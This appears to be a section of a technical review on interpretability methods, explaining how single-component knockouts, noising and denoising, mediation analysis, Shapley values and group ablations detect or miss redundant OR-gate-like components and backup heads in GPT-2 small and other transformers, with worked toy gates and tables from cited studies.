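| Input tested | On during noising test | Output | Noising decision | On during denoising test | Output | Denoising decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A3, A4 | 1 | discard | A1 | 0 | discard |
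| A2 | A3, A4 | 0 | keep | A1, A2 | 0 | discard |
| A3 | A2, A4 | 1 | discard | A1, A2, A3 | 1 | keep |
| A4 | A2 | 0 | keep | A1, A2, A4 | 1 | keep |

All four inputs feed OR gates, but only A3 is labelled correctly. Noising keeps A2 and A4, denoising keeps A3 and A4, and neither keeps A1. A2 is labelled AND because it appears only in the noising circuit, A3 is labelled OR because it appears only in the denoising circuit, and A4 is labelled additive because it appears in both. Running the two directions together with ACDC's combined threshold keeps the same three inputs.

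A better search would not recover A1. The circuit of A2, A3 and A4 outputs 1 by itself, so it is perfectly faithful. Removing those three edges from the model leaves only A1, and the output falls to 0, so the circuit also passes the removal test. These three edges already minimize both terms of the combined objective, so any method that prefers smaller circuits will leave out the fourth. Changing the order changes which input is missing, but the smallest solution always has three edges.

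The rule that a circuit needs every edge to pass both tests therefore applies to separate gates that feed the output directly, but not to gates in series. The test by Wang and colleagues would expose the missing input. If we remove A2 from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the model's stays at 1, because the model still has A1.

Swapping the gates causes the same problem. In (A1 AND A2) OR (A3 AND A4), each of the two pathways needs both of its components. Noising any one component again has no effect because the other pathway still works, and denoising any one has no effect because one component can't complete a pathway. Greedy searches in index order, one in each direction, again keep A2, A3 and A4 between them. This circuit resembles a backup pathway several components long more closely than a single OR gate does.

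Chen and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that greedy denoising can miss OR gates beneath one branch of an AND gate, depending on the search order. Their results on the name task suggest that such arrangements may exist in GPT-2 small. They found that several induction heads feed an S-inhibition head through an OR gate, and that S-inhibition and induction heads feed a name mover through an AND gate.

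Real components are rarely exact gates, so a nested input may still have a small effect when tested alone, and a low threshold might catch it. In the first constructed example, however, no threshold helps. To detect A1, an experimenter has to turn off A2 and leave on at least one input in the other branch, A3 or A4. Only three of the eight on/off combinations of the other three inputs meet that condition.

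## Measuring how one component's effect depends on the others

The nested gates show that the measured effect of one input can depend entirely on which other inputs are on. Philosophers have studied this problem for decades because it also makes the everyday test for causation fail. Under that test, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers rely on this test whenever they ablate a component, and that it systematically misses redundant causes.

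### Overdetermination and preemption

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and both rocks hit it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the everyday test neither throw broke it. This example, which Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes operate together and each would have been sufficient alone. The toy OR gate with both heads on is another case.

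In preemption, one cause prevents another sufficient cause from having any effect. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Mueller classifies GPT-2 small's backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

In preemption, researchers who have found the primary component can ablate it and see what takes over. Overdetermination has no primary component to start from, so Mueller expects that they will have to search over sets of components. Mueller's paper also says that a single ablation finds the primary component in preemption, but that is true only when the backup is imperfect. If Billy's rock is sure to break the bottle, removing Suzy's doesn't change the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) makes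 this point about both preemption and overdetermination.

That paper illustrates preemption with a lender who denies Alice a loan because she is a woman and therefore never runs the credit check, which she would have failed. Changing only her gender doesn't get her the loan, because the lender would then run the check and she would fail it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern solves this by holding part of the situation fixed. If no check fails in either case, changing her gender does change the outcome, so her gender counts as a cause. Similarly, in a network, we can freeze a backup head at its normal output while ablating the primary head. This shows what the primary head contributes, but measuring what the backup could contribute still requires ablating the primary head.

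A knockout that doesn't affect the model can also be informative if researchers make the same knockout in a proposed circuit and compare the results, as in the completeness test by Wang and colleagues. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that for a two-input OR gate, single knockouts are enough to rule out circuits that have only one of the inputs. Ablating A turns off a circuit that has only A but leaves the model on, and ablating B does the same for a circuit that has only B. According to the paper, finding a suitable set of interventions for larger networks, where redundancy can depend on context, is an open problem.

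Researchers disagree about how common overdetermination is. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, calls it ubiquitous in biological and artificial neural networks, but treats overdetermination and redundancy as the same thing. Mueller agrees that redundancy is common, but wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an effect has several causes, their contributions may often add up, and then each cause has a measurable effect of its own.

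Mueller still thinks the problem is worth solving, even if doing so takes more computation. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a method that misses redundant components will give a biased picture of what models do, not just an incomplete one. The problem mostly remains even though effects in a network are a matter of degree, because researchers usually apply a threshold to decide whether to keep or discard each component.

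### Two effects of the same component

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure how a component's effect depends on the others using mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change from a corrupted prompt to a clean one, the intermediate variable is a component M, and the outcome is a score such as the logit difference. The analysis uses four runs. The table shows their outputs when M is one of two inputs to a gate and the other input represents the rest of the model.

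| Run | M | Rest of the model | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noising | corrupted | clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising | clean | corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three quantities follow from these runs:

- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the clean output minus the noising output. This is what an ordinary knockout measures.
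- The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the denoising output minus the corrupted output.
- The mediated interaction (INT) is NIE − PIE. It is how much larger M's effect is when the rest of the model is clean than when the rest is corrupted.

For the OR gate, the NIE is 1 − 1 = 0, the PIE is 1 − 0 = 1, and INT is 0 − 1 = −1. The AND gate has an NIE of 1, a PIE of 0 and an INT of +1. For the additive gate, the NIE and PIE are both 1 and INT is 0.

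"The rest of the model" means everything that reaches the output without passing through M. Components that read M's output respond to it in all four runs, so the resulting changes in their outputs count as part of M's effect.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Judea Pearl, 2001) defined natural indirect effects and showed that a total effect is not simply the sum of the direct and indirect effects of the same change. In the OR gate, for example, M alone can raise the output by 1, and so can the rest of the model alone, but together they also raise it by only 1. The total effect is therefore 1 + 1 − 1, where the last term is INT.

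Epidemiologists use the same formula when an exposure and an intermediate condition affect each other's influence on a disease, as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* explains. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) write that statisticians often consider the interaction term, INT, a nuisance, but argue that it can carry useful clinical information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly treat INT in neural networks as a clue to what a component does. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) also derives separate quantities for restoring a component and ablating it. It constructs cases in which restoring any one component is sufficient but ablating any one is harmless, as in an OR gate.

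### When the interaction is large

INT depends on curvature, which is how far the rest of the computation is from linear. Suppose M and the rest of the model each contribute an amount, and the output is s − s²/4, where s is the sum of the two amounts. The output rises more slowly as s approaches 2, so this is a smoother version of the capped sum.

If each component supplies 1, the output is 0 with both off, 0.75 with one on and 1 with both on. M's PIE is 0.75 and its NIE is 0.25, so INT is −0.5. If each supplies 0.5, the three outputs are 0, 0.4375 and 0.75. The PIE is then 0.4375 and the NIE is 0.3125, so halving both contributions cuts INT to −0.125, a quarter of its earlier size.

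Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. To second order, INT is the product of the change in M, the change in the rest of the model, and the curvature that the two changes share. It is zero if the new prompt leaves either M or the rest of the model unchanged, if the later computation is linear over the relevant range, or if the two changes don't meet in any nonlinear part of it.

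A redundant component can therefore have an INT near zero if the corrupted prompt barely changes that component. INT also depends on both the component and the pair of prompts. In the first version of their paper, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that INT on the name task collapsed when they replaced tokens symmetrically instead of inserting three unrelated names. NIE and PIE then ranked the heads the same way.

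### From one component to a group

For a group of components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues break the effect of a joint knockout into three sums:

joint effect = sum of PIEs + sum of INTs + sum of cross-interactions

The first two sums add up to the total of the separate knockout effects. For the two-input OR gate, the PIEs sum to 2, the INTs sum to −2, and the single cross-interaction is +1, so the joint effect is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

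The signs are easy to confuse because INT and the cross-interaction have opposite signs for the same redundancy. In an OR gate with inputs A and B, each input has an INT of −1, but the cross-interaction between them is +1. INT is negative because A has less effect when B is on than when B is off, and the cross-interaction is positive because A has more effect once B is gone. For an AND gate, INT is positive and the cross-interaction is negative. The measured cross-interactions also change sign between the first and revised versions of the paper. For one backup head and the name movers, the value changes from −0.255 to +0.260.

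Measuring the sum of the cross-interactions among 26 heads takes only 28 runs per prompt: one with the model intact, one for each head ablated alone, and one with all 26 ablated. Finding out which heads are responsible is much harder because the sum contains about 67 million separate terms.

### The heads of the name task

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the name task. Each pair has a clean sentence and a second that uses the same template with three unrelated names. The table gives the results for 12 heads in logit-difference units, with each head's rank from most helpful to most harmful in brackets.

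| Head | Class | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 10.6 | backup | 0.309 (5) | 0.177 (15) | −0.132 |
| 10.1 | backup | 0.257 (6) | 0.110 (21) | −0.146 |
| 9.0 | backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
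| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest PIE in the model, but an ordinary knockout measures only about a ninth of it. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE. A researcher who kept the top ten heads by NIE would miss all four, while one who kept the top 26, the size of the published circuit, would miss only head 9.0.

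Name mover 9.6 scores lower than any of those four backups because removing it raises the logit difference. Removing it also raised the logit difference in the earlier sequence of knockouts by Wang and colleagues. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their NIE would keep 9.6, which places ninth among the 26 circuit heads.

Ranking by PIE has a different weakness, which is that it underrates heads that work through later heads. All nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by PIE. S-inhibition head 8.6 drops from first place to 133rd. These heads detect which name appears twice. Restoring one of them in a sentence about three other people can't help much, because the later heads that would use its signal have no "Mary" to copy.

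A count from the published measurements puts 19 of the circuit's 26 heads in the top 26 by NIE and 14 in the top 26 by PIE. Together, the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads. The missing three are the two negative name movers and head 11.2, which all have clearly negative scores on both measures.

These figures are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, which is enough to make them precise. But for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs is larger than the average PIE, so the averages are a poor guide to what a head does on any particular sentence.

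### Which backups respond to the name movers

INT compares a head's effect in two settings that also differ in every other respect, so the negative INTs of the name movers and backups suggest an OR gate but don't establish one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measured the cross-interaction between each backup and the three name movers, treated as one unit. Adding this cross-interaction to the backup's NIE gives the backup's effect once the name movers are removed.

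| Backup head | INT | Effect in the intact model | Cross-interaction with the name movers | Effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | −0.015 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | +0.017 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | +0.009 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | +0.097 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | +0.260 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | +0.015 | 0.045 | +0.066 | 0.111 |
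| 9.7 | +0.181 | 0.336 | +0.028 | 0.364 |
| 11.2 | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.596 | 0.237 |

Three of the four name-mover-like heads, 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, have almost the same effect with or without the name movers. The effect of head 10.2, which copies both names, rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. The largest change is in 11.2, which favours the wrong name in the intact model. Removing it improves the answer by 0.36 when the name movers are present but worsens it by 0.24 when they are absent. This agrees with the earlier knockout sequence, in which removing 11.2 did more damage than removing any other backup.

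The heads that change most don't have the most negative INTs. Head 11.2 has the largest cross-interaction but an INT of almost zero, while 10.10 has the most negative INT of the eight and no clear cross-interaction. So a negative INT isn't enough to identify a head that takes over from the name movers.

These results also raise doubt about the criterion for calling a head a backup. Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their direct effect after the name movers were removed, not by how much that effect had grown. A head that always contributes a moderate amount could meet this criterion without compensating for the removal. They reported growth for the group, but measured only what each head wrote directly to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the full effect of ablating the head, including how later heads respond.

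The large negative INT of 9.9 (−2.28) has a similar problem, since its pairwise cross-interactions with the eight backups add up to only 0.32. Larger combinations of heads could account for more, but copy suppression by head 10.7, which acts like the standing opponent in the earlier constructed example, probably explains part of the difference. In the denoising run, 9.9 still writes "Mary", but the sentence contains other names, so 10.7 has no "Mary" to attend to and suppresses little of 9.9's contribution. That would make the PIE much larger than the NIE even if no other head could replace 9.9.

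A positive cross-interaction can also occur between components that oppose each other rather than substitute for each other. All eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions, and the largest is +0.630, between heads 8.6 and 10.7. Removing 10.7 from the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.249, but removing it after 8.6 raises the difference by only 0.619. Head 8.6 helps the name movers select "Mary", so without it they promote "Mary" less and 10.7 has less to suppress.

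By contrast, all 36 pairings of S-inhibition heads with the earlier heads that supply them are negative, as expected for a chain in which each step depends on the one before. The effect of removing induction head 5.5 falls from 1.082 in the intact model to 0.579 after 8.6 is removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same pairwise measure to MLPs on the greater-than task, where one MLP does seem to overlap in function with two others.

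### Why removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

Ablating the circuit's 26 heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had already reported the surprising result that knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out the proposed circuit, on both the name task and the greater-than task.

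If all 144 heads output what they would on the corrupted sentence, no information about the real names reaches the last position, because MLPs can't move information between positions. The model should then have no consistent preference between "Mary" and "John", so a loss of 3.68 is roughly all of its original preference.

Ablating only the circuit's heads leaves the other 118 processing the real sentence. The extra loss of 1.07 means that these heads push the model towards "John", possibly because "John" appears twice and heads that promote words from earlier in the text would favour it if nothing corrected for the repetition.

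The same 118 heads help when the circuit is intact. In earlier tests by Wang and colleagues, ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.46. Whether these heads help or hurt depends on the circuit, and this AND-like dependence gives a negative cross-interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report −2.52, which means the joint effect is 2.52 smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

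A group can have a negative total and still contain redundancy. The separate effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66, which is 0.91 more than their joint effect. By that comparison alone, the circuit looks slightly AND-like, even though it contains heads 10.2 and 11.2, which both matter much more once the name movers are knocked out. The positive and negative terms largely cancel. Joint knockouts of large, mixed groups can hide a backup much as single knockouts do, and testing one class against another is more likely to reveal it.

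### Compiled programs with almost no interaction

Researchers often use Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, to test search methods on circuits they know exactly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found INT near zero in 99 of 129 such programs.

This is probably because of how the compiler builds a network. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own part of the residual stream and leaves out LayerNorm, which in a trained model makes the effect of each part of the stream depend on the rest. Changes to two variables therefore interact only where the program combines them in a nonlinear step. Compilation also doesn't require computing the same thing twice, so the compiler adds a backup only if the program contains one.

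If INT is zero, a component's NIE and PIE are equal, noising and denoising give it the same score, and there are no OR inputs for a search method to miss. ACDC succeeded on two compiled transformers in 2023, but those networks may not have contained the kind of structure it misses.

*InterpBench* (2024) uses more realistic networks, 86 small transformers trained to implement circuits generated by Tracr. In its tests, ACDC was clearly better than Subnetwork Probing but statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. ACDC and edge attribution patching should differ on an OR gate, because ACDC's greedy search under noising keeps only one input, while integrated gradients give credit to both. A benchmark with few OR gates can't show that difference. Training could have introduced interactions that the compiled versions lack, so the figure of 99 in 129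 may not apply exactly to these networks.

*InterpBench* describes itself as a worst-case test because a method that fails on such simple models will also fail on large ones. But passing doesn't show that a method will work on large models, and a method can pass without being tested on a redundant component. Mueller proposes building toy models that deliberately contain overdetermination and preemption, so that researchers can develop search methods on them before moving to larger networks. The toy transformer with one OR gate already covers overdetermination, but it can't exhibit preemption because its two heads run in parallel, so neither can affect the other's output.

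## Knocking out pairs, groups and sampled sets

The direct way to find redundancy that single knockouts miss is to disable several components in the same run. This works if the experimenter picks the right ones, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. The table gives the number of combinations for GPT-2 small and the time needed to test them at 100 knockouts a second.

| What to remove | Number of knockouts | Time |
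|---|---|---|
| Each head | 144 | 1.4 seconds |
| Each pair of heads | 10,296 | under 2 minutes |
| Each set of three heads | 487,344 | 81 minutes |
| Each set of four heads | 17,178,876 | 2 days |
| Each pair of edges (about 32,000 edges) | about 512 million | 59 days |
| Every subset of the heads | about 2.2 × 10⁴³ | about 7 × 10³³ years |

Testing every pair of heads is feasible, but the results are harder to interpret than single effects. Each cross-interaction combines four measurements, so it is noisier. And even if no pair interacted, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 515 of the 10,296 pairs.

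### A three-input OR

Pair tests can't detect an OR gate with three inputs when all three are on. Removing any one or two of the inputs A, B and C leaves the output at 1, and only removing all three turns it off. The single effects and the pairwise cross-interactions are therefore all 0, and the whole effect of 1 is in the three-way term. Similarly, an OR gate with ten inputs, all on, shows no effect until all ten are removed.

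Pair tests can also miss partial redundancy if the surplus is large enough. In the earlier example of three components that each supply 0.5 towards an output capped at 1, removing any two lowers the output by 0.5, so pair tests detect the redundancy. With a fourth such component, removing any two leaves a sum of exactly 1, so the output doesn't change.

### Overlapping MLPs in the greater-than task

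Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a pair test to find a previously unreported overlap in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, where the model has to name a later year. On 1,000 prompts, they measured the average logit of the later year endings minus the average logit of the others. They used mean ablation, with averages taken over prompts whose first year ended in 01.

Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. These add up to 0.891, but ablating both lowered the score by 1.107, so the cross-interaction is 1.107 − 0.891 = +0.216. MLP 2's effect therefore rises from 0.517 to 0.733 when MLP 1 is ablated. Ablating either MLP alone lowers the score, so neither behaves like the standing opponent described earlier, which also produces a positive cross-interaction.

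Earlier researchers had described the first four MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 doesn't rely on MLP 1. A chain should produce negative cross-interactions, as between the S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them, and most of the pairs fit this description:

| Pair of MLPs | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 |
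| 1 and 3 | −0.039 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

The signs were the same with resample ablation. The cross-interaction between MLPs 2 and 3 is positive, even though MLP 3 is supposed to rely on MLP 2. If both claims are right, the two MLPs also overlap in function, and the overlap outweighs the dependence. A value near zero, like that of MLPs 1 and 3, could also come from overlap and dependence that nearly cancel.

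Single knockouts had already shown that MLPs 1 and 2 matter, so the redundancy hid only the size of their combined effect. A complete search over MLPs is also realistic, because GPT-2 small has 12 of them and testing all 4,096 subsets would take about 41 seconds at the speed assumed above.

Some researchers use "redundancy" for something other than a positive cross-interaction. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested all seven knockout combinations for each of eight sets of three internal features, in a model trained on data from individual cells. It uses the word for joint effects smaller than the sum of the separate ones, which all 20 pairs in a companion study showed. With an OR gate, the joint effect is larger than the sum, so these results are not evidence of hidden backups.

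### Averages over sampled sets

When there are too many subsets to test, the usual solution is to sample them. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, scores each component using every subset. To calculate it, we turn all the components off, turn them on one at a time in some order, and record how much each one adds to the output. A component's score is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies this to neurons and estimates the average from samples.

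With two inputs there are only two orders, so the exact values are easy to work out:

| Gate | Added by the first input turned on | Added by the second | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Additive, each worth 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value detects both inputs of an OR gate, unlike a single knockout, and both inputs of an AND gate, unlike denoising. It also detects all four inputs of the nested gate (A1 OR A2) AND (A3 OR A4), where noising or denoising one input at a time gave every input a score of 0. The four inputs play equivalent roles and their scores must add up to 1, so each gets 1/4.

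However, the score can't distinguish the three gates or show which other component an input is redundant with. It also shrinks as redundancy increases. In an OR gate with n inputs, only the first one turned on changes the output, so each gets a score of 1/n. With 20 inputs that is 0.05, which a researcher could easily dismiss even though the 20 together control the whole output.

Such small scores are hard to separate from sampling noise. Knocking out GPT-2 small's heads one by one in a single order takes about 144 runs, so 100 orders take about 14,400, more than testing every pair. If a head's contribution in each order is always 0 or 1, the standard error of its average over 100 orders can be as large as 0.05.

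### Scoring redundancy and synergy separately

One way to tell the gates apart is to measure each pair's cross-interaction while varying which other components are on. In the three-input OR, the cross-interaction of A and B is 0 when C is on and +1 when C is off. Averaging the two gives +0.5, so this method detects redundancy that a pair test on the intact model misses.

Effects can also cancel out in an average. An exclusive-or of three inputs, A, B and C, is on when an odd number of them are on. The cross-interaction of A and B is +2 when C is off and −2 when C is on, so its average is 0. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove a related result for this gate. Some standard pair scores based on Shapley values are 0 for every pair, while others are plus or minus 1/4, a value that belongs to the three inputs together and not to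 any pair. They conclude that one signed number can't represent redundancy and synergy (their term for an effect that needs several components together) at the same time.

Their alternative looks at how much a component adds in every possible setting of the others, and records three numbers: its gain when all the others are off, its smallest gain and its largest. The smallest gain is the component's unique contribution. Redundancy is the gain alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain alone. On ideal gates this gives:

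| One input of | Gain alone | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Unique | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive, each worth 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (A1 OR A2) AND (A3 OR A4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are now distinct, but the nested gate still looks like a plain AND. A1 adds nothing alone, so the method assigns it no redundancy, even though A2 can replace it. The paper's pair scores fix this by recording the strongest redundancy and synergy that a pair shows in any setting. With A3 on and A4 off, A1 and A2 behave as an OR, so the pair scores detect their redundancy.

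Testing every setting is only possible for small groups. Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads from the name-task circuit to cover five known roles and tested all 1,024 subsets. These are the average pair scores, in logits:

| Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
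| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 |

The strongest redundancy was between duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5, which makes sense because both signal that a name has appeared twice. The name movers had both redundancy and synergy scores. They can partly replace one another, but they also depend on other heads to direct them to the right name. Synergy is larger than redundancy in both rows for heads with the same role, which contradicts a caption in the paper stating that redundancy dominates between such heads.

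The scores for individual heads are harder to interpret. Name mover 9.6 had a redundancy of 1.368, the highest of the ten. The paper links this to backup behaviour, but most of the score comes from the head's smallest gain of −1.214, which means that the head makes the answer worse in some settings. A head that others can fully replace would have a smallest gain of 0.

The paper also gives two conflicting definitions of a head's "gain alone". Its equations define it as the effect of turning on one head while the others are off, but its text equates it with the ordinary ablation score. For an OR input, the effect of turning on one head is 1 and the ablation score is 0, and using the ablation score would count all of the input's redundancy as synergy. The pair scores are the same under either definition.

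The ten heads include none of the eight backup name movers, so this analysis can't show that a backup replaces a name mover. Testing every subset of the full 26-head circuit would take 65,536 times as many runs, so someone still has to choose a small group before testing exhaustively.

### Choosing groups to test

Choosing groups at random is not promising, because a random set of ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads contains a given pair only about once in 229 draws and a given set of three about once in 4,061. Larger sets would contain them more often, but knocking them out would do more unrelated damage. Researchers therefore propose groups using signals that take less compute, then test those groups with a joint knockout.

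*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports such a test on four first-layer heads in a small transformer:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.843 | – |
| head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| all four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| four other first-layer heads | 0.847 | −0.004 |

The single drops add up to 0.366, so the joint drop is almost twice as large. The control group shows that removing just any four heads doesn't do the same damage. Three of the four heads look minor when removed alone, and a threshold of 0.1 would discard all three. However, some of the gap between the joint drop and the sum may come from measuring accuracy rather than logits.

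#### High gradient, small effect

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers with 16 heads and four MLPs to sort sequences of numbers, then tested them on longer sequences. Ye ranked the 20 components by the size of their weight gradients and by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated. Ye calls components that rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation "Gradient Bloats". They look important by gradient but dispensable when knocked out alone, as one might expect from partial redundancy.

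Across ten training runs, removing one Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a run's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 on average, and to zero in two runs. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but that figure comes from dividing the joint drop by the average single drop instead of the sum of the single drops. Ye counts 35 Bloats among the attention heads, or 3.5 per run. If the groups were about that size, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times as large. One run did not show the pattern. Its average single drop was 9 points and its joint drop was 14, less than twice the average single drop.

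Another comparison supports redundancy more directly. Ye removed the top two Bloats and, separately, the top two "Hidden Heroes", which are components with low gradients but large single effects. Removing the Bloats caused an average drop of 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the Heroes, even though Heroes rank higher in single knockouts. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 23.2 points for the Bloats and 9.4 for the Heroes.

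This approach reduces the search to one group per model, but it depends on redundant components having large gradients. When both inputs of the toy OR gate are on, the gradient is exactly zero, so neither input would count as a Bloat. The approach can find partial redundancy but misses perfect redundancy.

#### Heads that are active together

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) proposes groups of heads without using gradients or knockouts. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded the largest attention weight each head gave to any token, and marked the head "on" if that weight was above the head's own median. A statistical model then estimated how well each head's state predicted every other head's, and a clustering algorithm grouped the heads with strong links. Xu zeroed the heads in one chosen group and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups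 of the same size.

On ordinary text in OLMo 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, removing a group of ten early heads lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4% and raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 1.44, whereas removing random groups slightly lowered the loss. Three other tests, in OLMo and a similar model called Pythia, also passed, although one was weak. In that test, removing 25 heads spread over seven layers raised the loss by 2.69, compared with an average of 1.47 for random groups.

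The method failed on OLMoE, a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised MLPs. The clustering found a statistically convincing link among 22 heads, but removing them improved the model's predictions. Heads can evidently be active together without jointly doing anything useful, so Xu treats a cluster as only a proposal until a knockout confirms it.

Even a confirmed group may not be redundant. Xu's test compares the group with random groups, not with the sum of its members' separate effects, so ten heads that each contribute separately would also pass. Xu infers redundancy from one result in Pythia, where removing nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05, and explains it by suggesting that later layers partly rebuilt the lost output. But probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the same numbers would appear if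 the knockout had lowered most logits by about 3, with no rebuilding.

Clustering can also miss backups because it uses only activity from the intact model. If a head starts attending to the right name only after other heads are knocked out, that behavior doesn't appear in the data.

### One pair per circuit in a larger model

In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) tested pairs of components in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose 336 heads and 28 MLPs form 66,066 pairs. To narrow these down, Khemais first found a circuit for each of five versions of the name task with different names. A greedy search started from the corrupted prompt and restored up to six components, one at a time, to recover the right answer. Khemais then ablated the first head and the first MLP in each circuit, separately and together. Two circuits had no MLP, which left three pairs.

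The joint effects differed from the sums of the separate effects by 12.4%, 32.7% and 6.6%. These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether a pair is OR-like or AND-like. Khemais gives the sign only for the smallest, where the joint effect was 0.117 below the sum, which is AND-like. Khemais also looked for a rule that would predict the sign from the two single effects, found none, and argues that a simple one probably doesn't exist. If so, finding the sign requires running the joint knockout.

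The greedy search is a poor way to find redundant pairs. Like other searches for a small sufficient circuit, it tends to leave out a second set of components that could do the same job, so the circuit it finds is unlikely to contain both members of a redundant pair.

One of the five circuits may be an example. For the names Anna and Mike, restoring six heads fully recovered the right answer, so those heads were sufficient. But setting all six to zero left 76% of the original difference between the model's scores on the two prompts, compared with 17% to 40% for the other four circuits. This is what one would expect if other components could also produce the right answer, although zeroing so many heads may have had side effects. Khemais reports it as an exception and doesn't describe a second search with the six heads disabled.

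## Looking for backups after the primary heads are removed

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) disable a set of heads that have already been explained, such as GPT-2 small's three name movers, and run a second search for heads that matter more without them. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in much the same way. Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, turns this procedure into a score for every head, which can be computed without knowing the right answer.

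### Ranking heads by growth

Call the known set S. The procedure is:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each head outside S by itself and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all of S together and record the new logits.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each other head again and record the change from step 3.
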